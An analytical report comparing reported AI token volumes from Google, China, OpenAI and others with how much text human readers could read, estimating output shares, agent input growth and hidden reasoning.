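# How much AI output could people read? Token volumes compared with human reading capacity

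## What is being compared, and who has compared it before?

A large language model is an AI system that takes in text and continues it; ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on one. AI companies measure the text their models process in small units called tokens. Several companies publish their totals, which have grown several-fold a year. Human reading capacity is the amount of text that a given group of people could read in a given period. Dividing it by the amount of text that AI writes in the same period gives a rough estimate of the share that group could read.

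The question matters in practice because many plans for supervising AI assume that a person can look at what a system produced. For example, a programmer approves code before it is used, or an auditor reviews the log of what a system did overnight. Whether supervision requires someone to read everything is a separate dispute, but any plan that relies on human readers has to account for how much they would have to read.

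### Tokens in and tokens out

A token is the unit of text that a language model takes in or produces. Software splits text into tokens from a fixed list before the model processes it. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer words are split into several. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, which is about 1.33 tokens per word. *People use AI more than you think*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, states the ratio backwards, as three quarters of a token per word, but does the calculation correctly.

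A model processes both the tokens it takes in and the tokens it produces. A 30-word question with a 300-word answer comes to about 440 tokens, 40 of input and 400 of output. The input is often much longer than what the user typed, because it can include an attached document, a web page or standing instructions from the company that runs the service.

Most companies report tokens processed, which includes both input and output, but AI writes only the output. Alan D. Thompson (2026), an analyst who keeps a running tally of AI output, interprets "processed" this way and takes "generated" to mean output alone. Where a company gives only a processed total, he assumes that a quarter of it was output. Not all output is meant for people to read, because many recent models write reasoning tokens as they work towards an answer, and the user sees these only in summary or not at all. Thompson estimates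 that reasoning leads to 10 to 40 times as many tokens per query.

Agents push the totals up much further. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code and reading the results before it continues. At each step the model rereads the whole record so far, including its own earlier text and everything the tools returned. Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and takes 40 steps, writing 500 tokens and getting 1,500 back from a tool at each step. It reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 80,000 at the fortieth. Over the whole task, its input is 1.64 million tokens and its output is 20,000.

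In this invented example, the agent wrote just over 1% of the tokens processed, so a huge reported total can contain little writing. But the 20,000 tokens it wrote for that one task would still take about an hour to read. Thompson's rule of thumb is that agents generate tens of thousands of tokens where a simple chat used hundreds.

Heavy users now go through more tokens than anyone could type or read. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's top user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month (Axios, *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*, 2026). One person reading eight hours a day, every day, would need about 1,800 years to read one month's tokens, though much of that total is probably input rather than output.

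### The readable fraction

The comparison comes down to one formula:

F = (N × h × r) / (V × s)

F is the readable fraction. N is the number of readers counted, h is the hours each reads per day, and r is the tokens each reads per hour. V is the number of tokens the AI systems process per day, and s is the share of those tokens that is output. The numerator is the readers' total capacity in tokens per day, and the denominator is the systems' daily output in tokens. If F is 1, the readers have just enough capacity to read all the output.

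A reasonable working value for r is 19,000 tokens an hour, based on an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute, times 60 minutes, times 1.33 tokens per word.

Suppose ten people at a firm each spend an hour a day reading what the firm's agents write. Together they can read 190,000 tokens a day. The agents process 20 million tokens a day and 5% of that is output, so they write 1 million. F is 190,000 divided by 1 million, or 0.19, so the ten readers could read about a fifth of the output. If the agents' volume then grows tenfold while everything else stays the same, F drops to 0.019. The firm would then need 100 readers to read about a fifth of the output, and more than 500 to read all of it.

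An error in any input changes the answer by the same factor. If the true output share is half the assumed value, the true readable fraction is double. N affects the answer most, since it can stand for billions of literate adults or for a team of five, so a value of F means little unless we know whose reading it describes.

F is also an upper bound. It describes what people could read if no two of them read the same page and they all read for meaning. Reading closely enough to find errors takes longer.

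### Words supplied and words attended to

The idea of comparing the supply of words with the attention available for them is about fifty years old. In 1975 Japan's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications carried out an Information Flow Census. The communication scholar Martin Hilbert (2012) recounts its history in *How to Measure “How Much Information”?*. The ministry began by counting binary digits, but felt that this gave text too little weight relative to pictures and sound, so it switched to words. It therefore had to set conversion rates, some of them hard to defend. A minute of speech on the radio counted as 120 words, and a minute of television as 1,320. The ministry counted the words supplied separately from the words people read or heard, and found that supply was growing much faster than consumption.

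Ithiel de Sola Pool, a media scholar at MIT, adopted the approach to compare Japan and the United States, and in 1983 published "Tracking the Flow of Information" in the journal *Science*. Pool counted only words, leaving out pictures and music. He covered newspapers, television, radio, records, telephone calls, direct mail, fax and telegrams from 1960 to 1977, according to *TMI*, a summary in the Columbia Journalism Review. For each medium he estimated how many words a year it supplied to Americans, how many they consumed, and what a word cost. He also reduced the consumption figures by what he called a "percentage of inattention". Hilbert (2015), in *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories*, thinks this correction is sensible in principle but dubious in practice, because data on attention are scarce and ambiguous.

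Neuman, Park and Panek (2012) report in *Tracking the Flow of Information into the Home* that Pool found supply growing by 8.8% a year and consumption by 3.3%. Over 17 years, those rates multiply supply by a little more than four and increase consumption by about three quarters. The ratio of supply to consumption doubles roughly every 13 years. Pool also found that the price per word was falling steeply and that a growing share of the flow was electronic.

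W. Russell Neuman, who had written with Pool in the 1980s, and his co-authors extended the count to 2005. National totals in quadrillions of words are hard to picture, so they divided them by the number of households and the days in the year. They also switched from words to minutes, converting print at 240 words a minute, almost the speed used to calculate the 19,000 tokens an hour above. Supply meant whatever was available in a typical home on a typical day. For broadcast television, for example, they multiplied the number of stations in an average market by the hours each was on the air and by the number of sets in the house. They estimated consumption from audience ratings, time diaries and industry surveys.

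In 1960 a typical American household had 82 minutes of media available for every minute its members consumed. By 2005 the figure was 884. Most of the growth came from television, especially cable, where the usual number of channels rose from 8 to 110. Print did much worse. The average household bought 1.1 newspapers in 1960 and 0.5 in 2005, and its newspaper reading fell from 18 minutes a day to 7. Over the 45 years the ratio of supply to consumption rose by about 5.4% a year, close to the 5.3% that Pool's growth rates imply for the earlier period.

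These ratios mean that households attended to about 1.2% of their media supply in 1960 and about 0.11% in 2005. I would be wary of treating those percentages as early values of the readable fraction, if only because of the sets-per-house multiplication.

 

In this count, a family that bought a second television doubled its broadcast supply without gaining any programmes, and the average number of working sets rose from 1 to 2.7 over the period. The same evening news also counts once in every home. Each of those 110 channels had viewers somewhere, however high the ratio was in one home, but a chatbot's answer usually goes to one person, and if that person skips it, nobody reads it. Neuman and colleagues also used the time people actually spent, whereas F uses the time they could spend.

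The consumption figures are less certain than the ratios suggest. For radio, a survey that asked people to recall their day hour by hour gave four minutes of listening per person, while commercial ratings gave an hour and twenty minutes. Both showed listening in steep decline. Hilbert concludes from the Japanese census that a trend can be trustworthy even when the unit is debatable, provided the unit stays the same. Likewise, the growth of a company's token total should be easier to trust than any statement about how much reading that total represents.

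Neuman and colleagues thought people needed help with a choice of nearly a thousand to one. They argued that audiences had stopped waiting for whatever editors and broadcasters sent them and had begun using search engines and recommendation systems to find what they wanted. People were already using software to select what they read well before AI generated much of it.

In *Measuring Consumer Information*, Bohn and Short measured only the words people took in, not the words supplied. They multiplied the number of Americans using each medium by their hours of use and by the words it delivers per second, which is effectively the top line of F. Their total for 2008, outside working hours, was 10,845 trillion words, or about 100,500 per person per day. The abstract of their article gives 1,080 trillion, an error of a factor of ten that Hilbert's 2015 review repeats; only the larger total fits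 the daily figure. Pool's estimate for 1980 was 4,500 trillion, so intake grew by about 140% over 28 years, or around 3% a year, a period that included the arrival of cable television, home computers and the web. Part of the increase may come from the method, since Bohn and Short made no deduction for inattention.

### Comparisons with what people say and write

The best-known recent comparisons are between AI output and human output, not human attention. In February 2024, Sam Altman posted on X that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day and that all people on Earth generated about 100 trillion. He was partly arguing for more chips. Telangana Today's *OpenAI generates 100 billion daily words, says Sam Altman* (2024) quotes him as adding that reaching the human total would "need more GPUs". By his numbers, OpenAI was producing a thousandth as many words as humanity, and the average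 person was producing about 12,500 words a day. He did not explain where the human figure came from.

Altman returned to the subject in December 2025, this time counting in tokens, when the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2025) interviewed him for the Big Technology podcast episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*. He said an AI company might be generating something like 10 trillion tokens a day, while 8 billion people might put out 20,000 each, or 160 trillion in total. One company would then produce a sixteenth as much as humanity. Altman expected a single company's models to pass all of humanity, then reach ten times its output and later a hundred times. He hedged all this heavily, calling the numbers "horribly rough" and the comparison "really silly", and he pointed out that only a company's output tokens belong in it, according to the transcript in *Sam Altman's Explanation*, from the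 investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives.

Thompson has done the most to spell out the assumptions behind such a figure. He estimates that people produce 176 trillion tokens a day. He starts from about 13,000 spoken words per person per day, the result of a 2024 study that recorded 2,197 people in 22 samples and lowered an earlier estimate of 16,000. He then adds 3,000 words for typing and other writing, without citing a study for that part, and multiplies the combined 16,000 words by 8.3 billion people and by 1.33 tokens per word. An earlier version of his estimate, in *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026), assumed 20,000 words per person and came to 213 trillion tokens.

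| Estimate | Words per person per day | Human output, trillion tokens a day | AI output beside it, trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2024 | 12,500 | 133 | 0.13 (OpenAI) |
| Altman, December 2025 | 15,000 | 160 | 10 (one company) |
| Thompson, earlier version | 20,000 | 213 | 13.3 (one leading model, 2025) |
| Thompson, later version | 16,000 | 176 | about 60 (all companies, end of 2025) |

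The highest value in the human column is little more than 50% above the lowest, which is fairly close agreement for guesses of this kind. The values in the AI column vary far more, and they cover different things in different rows.

Thompson projected that the output of all AI models would pass human output by June 2026, and that a single company's would do so by January 2027. He estimates that Chinese companies produced about 29 trillion output tokens a day at the end of 2025, nearly half of the world total, which puts that total near 60 trillion. He assumes output grows tenfold each year, so the world total would reach the human figure of 176 trillion in a little under six months. ByteDance, the Chinese company he ranks as the largest single producer, starts from 15.75 trillion and would reach it just after the end of 2026.

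Thompson calls the tenfold growth a stylised projection. With fivefold growth, the first crossing would move to around the end of August 2026, and with threefold growth, to late December. Using his older human total of 213 trillion would delay it by only about a month. The starting point of 60 trillion is the weaker part, because some of it assumes that a quarter of processed tokens are output. If a company's true share is a tenth, that company's estimate is two and a half times too high. Thompson last updated his tally on 26 May 2026, shortly before the first date, so the crossing was still a forecast.

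Counts of published text give a different result. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported an analysis of 65,000 web addresses by Graphite, a firm that helps websites rank in search results. New articles by AI had briefly outnumbered those by people, but the numbers were about equal by the time of the report. The analysis counts only articles on the open web, and most of what models write goes instead to one user or to another program.

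How much people say and write is a poor guide to how much they can read, because they take in many more words than they produce. Thompson puts the average person's output at 16,000 words a day, while Bohn and Short estimated that the average American took in more than six times as many, much of it from television and radio. Reading 16,000 words at 238 words a minute takes 67 minutes, so even if AI output matched everything humanity says and writes, 8.3 billion people could divide it among themselves and read all of it in that time each day. The 8.3 billion include small children and adults who cannot read, so the people who can would need longer.

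## How many tokens do companies and governments report?

Google and the Chinese government publish the largest token totals. Google's total covers what its models process across its products, such as Search and the Gemini chatbot, while China's is meant to cover the whole country. Other companies occasionally release figures, usually for one part of their business. All of these figures count tokens processed, which includes input as well as output.

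The announcements give tokens per minute, day, month or year. The table converts every figure to tokens per day, taking a month as 30.4 days. An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to a model and receive the answers.

| Date | Reported figure | Trillion tokens a day | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion a month | 0.32 | Google, all products |
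| May 2025 | 480 trillion a month | 16 | Google, all products |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion a month | 32 | Google, all products |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 43 | Google, all products |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 105 | Google, all products |
| Third quarter 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 10 | Google's API |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 10 billion a minute | 14 | Google's API |
| First quarter 2026 | 16 billion a minute | 23 | Google's API |
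| Second quarter 2026 | 22 billion a minute | 32 | Google's API |
| Third quarter 2026 | nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 | Google's API |
| Early 2024 | 100 billion a day | 0.1 | China |
| End of June 2025 | over 30 trillion a day | 30 | China |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion a day | 100 | China |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion a day | 140 | China |
| June 2026 | over 500 trillion a day | 500 | China |
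| Year to June 2025 | over 500 trillion a year | 1.4 | Microsoft's Foundry service |
| October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 8.6 | OpenAI's API |

### Google's two series

*I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), the text of a speech by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at the company's developer conference, gives the totals for May 2024, May 2025 and May 2026. Google announced the two totals in between during 2025. Pichai described the totals as what Google processes "across our surfaces", meaning its products, but he did not list them. These products presumably include the AI summaries at the top of search results, which have more than 2.5 billion monthly users and which people see without asking for them. He also defined tokens as units of data, and Google's models take in pictures, sound and video as well as text, so some of the 3.2 quadrillion tokens were not text.

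The API series has a narrower and clearer definition, counting only Google's own models and only direct use by customers. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute for the third quarter of 2025. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, used the same wording to report more than 16 billion, and the figure reached about 22 billion in July, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Luis Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, lists five quarters, ending with nearly 32 billion in October. Because the definition has not changed, this is probably the most trustworthy trend in the table.

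In May 2026 the API was handling about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day, roughly a quarter of the 105 trillion for all products. The larger total most likely includes the API tokens, because Pichai cites the API figure in his speech to help explain that total. If the total excludes them, Google was processing about 132 trillion tokens a day.

In July, Pichai updated the API figure but gave no new total for all products. If token volume in the rest of Google's business had grown as fast as the API's did between May and October, the company would have been processing about 177 trillion tokens a day by then.

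API use is also heavily concentrated. By July, nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in a year, and 35 had already passed 10 trillion by April. The OpenAI user Altman described, at 100 billion tokens a month, would use 1.2 trillion a year, just above the 1 trillion threshold.

### Who counted China's tokens?

The early Chinese figures all come from the National Data Administration. Its head, Liu Liehong, said in August 2025 that daily use had grown from 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to more than 30 trillion by the end of June 2025, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). The agency later reported 100 trillion a day for the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion for March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *China's daily AI token usage surges past 140 trillion* (2026). English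 reports often write "token calls", a literal translation of the Chinese term, but the figures count tokens, not requests, so a single question to a chatbot can add hundreds to the total.

The figure of 500 trillion comes instead from a report by the state broadcaster CCTV on 27 August 2026, according to IT之家's *中国日均词元调用量突破500万亿，国产大模型稳居全球第一梯队* (2026). That item, on a Chinese technology news site, does not identify who counted the tokens. 人民日报, the Communist Party's main newspaper, repeated the number in September, again without a source, in *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026). In July, the National Bureau of Statistics' newspaper had given a vaguer figure of several hundred trillion a day (国家统计局, 2026).

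Meanwhile, people close to the original series kept using the older figure of 140 trillion. The day after CCTV's report, the director of the National Institute of Data Development told an industry fair that daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens in March, as Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. The organisers of the World Internet Conference still used that figure in a briefing in November, according to 人民网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026). They may have preferred an official number to a newer one, but the continued use of 140 trillion suggests that the National Data Administration had not adopted 500 trillion as the next point in its own series.

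In October, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, reported with partners that daily use in China was about 500 trillion tokens in June 2026, nearly four times the level of December 2025. The figures appear in 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), a financial news item labeled as written by AI from third-party data.

The academy's ratio does not fit the administration's series. The academy's 500 trillion is nearly four times the December level, which implies a little over 125 trillion in December, but the administration gave 100 trillion for the end of the year. Steady growth from the academy's December level would have brought the total to about 250 trillion by March, while the administration gave 140 trillion. Either use accelerated sharply in the spring, or the academy counts more than the administration does.

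The administration's figures had risen by only 40% in the first three months of the year. Getting from 140 trillion to 500 trillion tokens by June would have taken growth of about 260% in the next three. Google's API grew by less than 40% between its April and July announcements. A real surge is still possible, and the CCTV report attributed the demand for computing to the spread of agents.

Annual totals provide a check on the daily figures. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports that the official survey found 21.1 quadrillion tokens for 2025, or an average of 58 trillion a day. The same survey put daily use at just over 1 trillion in January and 100 trillion in December. If daily use had grown at a steady rate from January to the June figure of 30 trillion, and at another steady rate from June to December, the year's total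 would be only 14.8 quadrillion. The official total is about 40% higher, and the gap would be wider if growth accelerated within each half of the year. The survey may have included models that organisations run for themselves, which counts from AI platforms would miss, but this explanation is a guess.

In *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026), the market research firm iiMedia (艾媒咨询) put China's total at 24.6 quadrillion tokens for 2025 and forecast 111.8 quadrillion for 2026. Its 2025 figure is 17% above the official one, so the firm is evidently counting something slightly different.

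If China used 100 trillion tokens a day in January and February, 140 trillion from March to May, and 500 trillion from June to December, its total for the year would be 126 quadrillion. That total leaves out any growth between the reported figures or after the last one. The running total would pass 100 quadrillion in early November and iiMedia's forecast in the first days of December. If use instead kept growing by 40% a quarter from the end of 2025, as it did up to March, the year's total would be about 77 quadrillion. A forecast of around 100 quadrillion is too low for one version of the Chinese data and too high for the other, so it does not show which is right.

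China has no settled rules for counting tokens. On 20 November 2026, Liu said his agency would work on completing the standards for metering and billing them, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026). Until then, two Chinese totals with the same name may measure different things. One point to settle is whether a foreign customer's use of a Chinese model counts toward China's total.

### Other companies

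OpenAI said at its developer conference in October 2025 that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, slightly less than Google's API at about the same time. That figure excludes ChatGPT. Microsoft reported more than 500 trillion tokens for the year to June 2025 on Foundry, the service through which it sells access to models. That averages about 1.4 trillion a day, but use grew fast during the year, so the daily volume in the final months must have been well above the average.

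Thompson's tally lists ByteDance at 15.75 trillion output tokens a day at the end of 2025. He assumes that a quarter of processed tokens are output, so ByteDance would have processed 63 trillion a day, more than 60% of the official Chinese total at the time. That share is plausible for the country's largest producer, but it could also be that high because the national count missed much of everyone else's use.

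### Counting the same token twice

AI companies sell each other's models, so adding up their totals can count the same text more than once. Suppose a law firm uses Anthropic's model Claude through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to whichever company hosts the chosen model, in this case Google's cloud. If the firm's software sends and receives 1 million tokens in a day, OpenRouter can count them as traffic, Google as work done on its servers and Anthropic as use of its model, and the three totals then add up to 3 million.

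Google's API series includes only its own models, which avoids double counting. Microsoft's total is harder to combine with others because Foundry sells OpenAI's models along with many others. Adding it to OpenAI's API figure would count some tokens twice unless OpenAI left out what Microsoft sells.

Some reported totals overlap, so adding them together would count some tokens twice. Any complete total for China already includes ByteDance's tokens, and the totals of the companies that host the models already include OpenRouter's. A world estimate should therefore start from a few large totals that do not overlap and then allow for the tokens they miss.

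When an agent rereads its own records, the model processes those tokens again at each step. Its operator is right to report them each time, so rereading does not cause this kind of double counting.

### What the totals leave out

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without any company seeing the tokens. According to Pichai, people had downloaded Google's open Gemma models more than 900 million times by July 2026, up from 500 million in April. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one developer's automated tests can download the same model hundreds of times.

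As a made-up example, if one download in a hundred were in daily use and each copy processed 100,000 tokens a day, the total would be 0.9 trillion tokens a day. That is under 1% of what Google's products process, so use on laptops and phones would have to be much heavier to change the world total. Companies that run open models on their own or rented servers probably process far more than laptops and phones do. A single firm running agents on its code around the clock could process as many tokens as a very large number of laptops.

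AI companies also use their own models but rarely report how much. Pichai said in May 2026 that Google's internal developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day. He did not say whether the total for all products includes these tokens, but they equal only about 3% of that total, so counting them or not makes little difference. Internal use could matter more at a company that sells mostly to programmers, which may well use its own models more heavily relative to its size.

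Totals that describe products and customers presumably also leave out the text that models write during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Some of these attempts would interest an auditor who wanted to know how a model came to behave as it does.

### Do the totals measure use or computing effort?

Pichai called tokens "another great proxy" for how widely people are adopting AI. Liu goes further, treating them as an indicator of how much value the AI industry can create. But a token count measures how much work the computers did. It can rise because more people use AI, because the same people ask for more, or because a new model uses more tokens for the same task.

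For example, use of Google's internal tools rose from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than 3 trillion in May. Nearly all of the increase must have come from more tokens per person, because Google's programming staff did not grow sixfold in two months. In China, Tencent said its model Hunyuan 3 drew 68 times as many token calls in its first week as the model before it, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). We can infer very little from this about how many more people were using it. TechNode likewise describes the national figure as a measure of total processing, not of users.

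Other Google data suggest that the objection can be overstated. Between May 2025 and May 2026, the Gemini app grew from 400 million to over 900 million monthly users, and daily requests in the app grew more than sevenfold. Google's total tokens grew by a factor of 6.7. If requests across Google's other products grew at a similar rate to those in the app, tokens per request hardly changed. But the app is only one product, and the trends may have been quite different for search summaries or overnight coding tasks.

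I think the critics are right that a token total is a poor measure of how many people use AI or how much it helps them. This matters less for a comparison with reading capacity. If an agent writes 20,000 tokens of useless code, a person who wants to check its work still has to read all of them.

### A world total for mid-2026

Google's 105 trillion tokens a day, China's 500 trillion and OpenAI's API at its October 2025 level add up to about 614 trillion. Adding Google's API separately would bring the total to about 645 trillion, but Google's 105 trillion probably already includes it. OpenAI's figure was eight months old by June. If OpenAI's API had grown as fast as Google's did over the three quarters to July, it would have been processing about 27 trillion tokens a day, raising the 614 trillion total to 632 trillion.

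| Trillion tokens a day, mid-2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 193 | 500 | 500 |
| Google | 105 | 105 | within the rest of the world |
| OpenAI's API | 9 | 27 | within the rest of the world |
| Rest of the world | 0 | 70 | about 530 |
| Total, rounded | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The low total uses the National Data Administration's March figure of 140 trillion instead of the 500 trillion. It increases that figure by 37.5%, which is how much Google's API volume grew between the April and July announcements. It also adds nothing for companies missing from the table, so the true figure is very unlikely to be lower unless the official Chinese series is badly inflated.

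The middle total is the full 500 trillion plus 70 trillion for everything else, including ChatGPT, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and organisations that run their own models. The 70 trillion is a guess, equal to two thirds of Google's total, but doubling it would raise the world figure by only 10%.

The high total uses Thompson's estimate that Chinese companies produced nearly half of the world's output tokens at the end of 2025. If China also processed nearly half of the world's tokens in June 2026, its 500 trillion a day would put the world total at just over 1 quadrillion a day. The rest of the world would then be processing about five times as much as Google alone, which seems high but not absurd.

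The middle total of 700 trillion is the best single estimate. Most of the difference between it and the low total depends on whether one accepts the Chinese figure for June. A published method for that figure would therefore narrow the range more than several new company announcements would.

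## How much of the reported total is text that AI wrote and a person could read?

AI systems processed about 700 trillion tokens a day in mid-2026, but only a small part of that was text a model wrote for someone to read. Most of the tokens were input. The output also included reasoning that users never see, pictures and sound, and text that one program passed to another. Subtracting these leaves visible output, meaning the answers, documents and code that reach a person. The evidence is good for input and fair for reasoning, but the amounts for pictures, sound and machine-to-machine text are largely guesses.

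### Why input dominates

An agent rereads its whole record at every step because a language model does not remember earlier calls. The program that runs the agent has to send the full conversation each time, as *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) describes. Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, put this as a sum:

input at one step = S + H + p

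S is the standing instructions, H is everything exchanged in earlier steps, and p is the newest message or tool result. S stays about the same length and p is usually short, but H grows at every step and includes the model's own writing.

Suppose the instructions and the task total 5,000 tokens. The model writes 300 tokens at each of ten steps, and a tool returns 1,700 tokens after each of the first nine.

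| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total processed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 300 | 5,300 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 300 | 12,600 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 300 | 21,900 |
| 5 | 13,000 | 300 | 46,500 |
| 10 | 23,000 | 300 | 143,000 |

The model wrote 3,000 of the 143,000 tokens, or 2.1%. The distinct text came to 23,300 tokens, so each token appears in the total about six times on average. The 300 tokens the model wrote in the first step count ten times, once as output and nine times as input.

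Output is a smaller share of the tokens in longer tasks, because it grows in proportion to the number of steps, while input grows roughly with the square of that number. Over 100 steps, the same agent would process 10.4 million tokens and write 30,000, or less than 0.3%. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which a model that takes T turns of m tokens each reads m × T(T + 1)/2 tokens. Its agents averaged about 55 turns, which implies that they read each token about 28 times on average.

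Real sessions can be longer still. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) follows one coding session to its 261st step, where the model read 166,721 tokens and wrote 151. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding task given to an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, mainly because of the input. A fairly small number of agents can therefore account for most of a company's total.

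Providers avoid repeating most of this work by caching. They store the results of processing the earlier text and reuse them at the next step. They usually charge about a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens. In the ten-step example, 117,000 of the 140,000 input tokens could come from the cache. Cached tokens still appear in usage records as input, although they contain nothing new. In the experiments in *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), each run processed about 186 million tokens, of which only 13 million were new.

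### What share of the total is output?

In simple chat, the model writes more than the user. Ding and colleagues list five public collections of chatbot conversations in which the average reply is 1.5 to 6.3 times as long as the average prompt. Output would be 60% to 86% of the tokens if the service sent the model only the latest message.

But chat services resend the conversation too. In one of those collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M, conversations average two turns, with prompts of about 70 tokens and replies of about 215. When the second call includes the first exchange, output falls to half of the total tokens. If the service also adds 1,000 tokens of standing instructions to each call, its share falls to 15%.

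Thompson assumes that output makes up 25% of tokens, which he calls typical of chat, and notes that input has a larger share in agents and coding. His page also gives an output share of 23% for Google, but that figure is OpenAI's estimated output, about 300 trillion tokens a month, divided by Google's total of 1.3 quadrillion, so it isn't the output share of either company.

Figures from the Chinese company DeepSeek support his assumption better. Over 24 hours in February 2025, users and their software sent 608 billion tokens through its website, app and API, and the models wrote 168 billion, or 22% of the total. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces these figures. They cover only one day at one company, early in the spread of agents, but they include ordinary chat users, whom most other data miss.

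Much of the other evidence comes from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected daily figures for 249 models between January and April 2025. The average model took in 734 million tokens a day and wrote 55 million, or 7% of the total. Two coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, accounted for nearly four fifths of the tokens used by the ten largest apps. The data also include chat with fictional characters, but not ChatGPT or other companies' own apps.

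Using data from nearly the same months, Ding and colleagues found that the median model on OpenRouter wrote 11 tokens for every 100 it read, or 10% of the total. This is higher than Fradkin's figure, probably because a median counts little-used and popular models equally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the largest average input in Fradkin's data, wrote only 2 tokens for every 100 it read.

Ding and colleagues also ran 820 tasks in which models used tools such as a web browser or Google Maps. They report that the ratio of output to input was 2 to 30 times lower than in general traffic, but their table shows a 55-fold drop for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 9.9 tokens written per 100 read to 0.18.

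*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 and the average reply from about 150 to 400, so output fell from 9% of the total to 6%. Programming was the main cause, because it rose from 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November and its prompts often exceeded 20,000 tokens.

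Even that 6% is now out of date, because agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 21.5% in December 2025 to 63.8% in June 2026 and 76.8% in September, according to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026).

Output shares are much lower in 2026 data on coding agents. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) gathered the logs of 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The agents read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) followed one developer for 28 days, during which the agent read 15.3 billion tokens and wrote 20.2 million. The output share can be just as low when an agent writes prose. Claude wrote 130,000 tokens while drafting and correcting *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), and read 44.4 million from the cache.

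Benchmarks give somewhat higher shares of AI-written text. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) ran 26 models on 50 tasks, and *The Endless Exam* (2026) ran three models on mathematical constructions with access to code and the web. In *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (2026), the ordinary agent processed 2.69 million tokens on an average task and wrote 38,000, or 1.4%. Each benchmark task starts afresh, whereas a developer may make many requests in one session. Zhu and colleagues warn that benchmarks underestimate this build-up.

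| Source | Traffic | Output as a share of tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Public chat collections, without resent history | 60–86% |
| Thompson | Assumption for companies that publish only a total | 25% |
| Atlas Cloud | All DeepSeek services, one day in February 2025 | 22% |
| Ding and colleagues | Median model on OpenRouter, February to May 2025 | 10% |
| Fradkin | OpenRouter, January to April 2025 | 7% |
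| Aubakirova and colleagues | OpenRouter, up to November 2025 | 9%, falling to 6% |
| *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* | 26 models on a benchmark | 1.1–3.2% |
| *The Endless Exam* | Three models on a benchmark | 0.9–1.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 43 developers' coding agents | 0.34% |
| *PCF All The Way Down* | Drafting one paper | 0.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | One developer's coding agent | 0.13% |

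All the agent figures in the table include cached tokens. If Zhu and colleagues had excluded them, output would be 7% of their total instead of 0.34%. So if a company's announced total excludes cached tokens, output is probably a much larger share of that total than these figures suggest. The estimates below assume that the announced totals include cached tokens.

### Hidden reasoning

Aubakirova and colleagues report that reasoning models handled more than half of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. This figure counts every token that passed through those models, including prompts, so it is not the share of reasoning tokens. They also report that replies grew from 150 to 400 tokens, and they attribute most of that growth to reasoning. If reasoning made up between half and all of the increase, it was 31% to 63% of output when replies reached 400 tokens.

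Direct counts of reasoning's share of output mostly fall in the same range. Reasoning was 41% of what Codex wrote for the developers in Zhu and colleagues' study, and 39% to 49% of output for the three models in *The Endless Exam*. *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* reports a higher share of two thirds.

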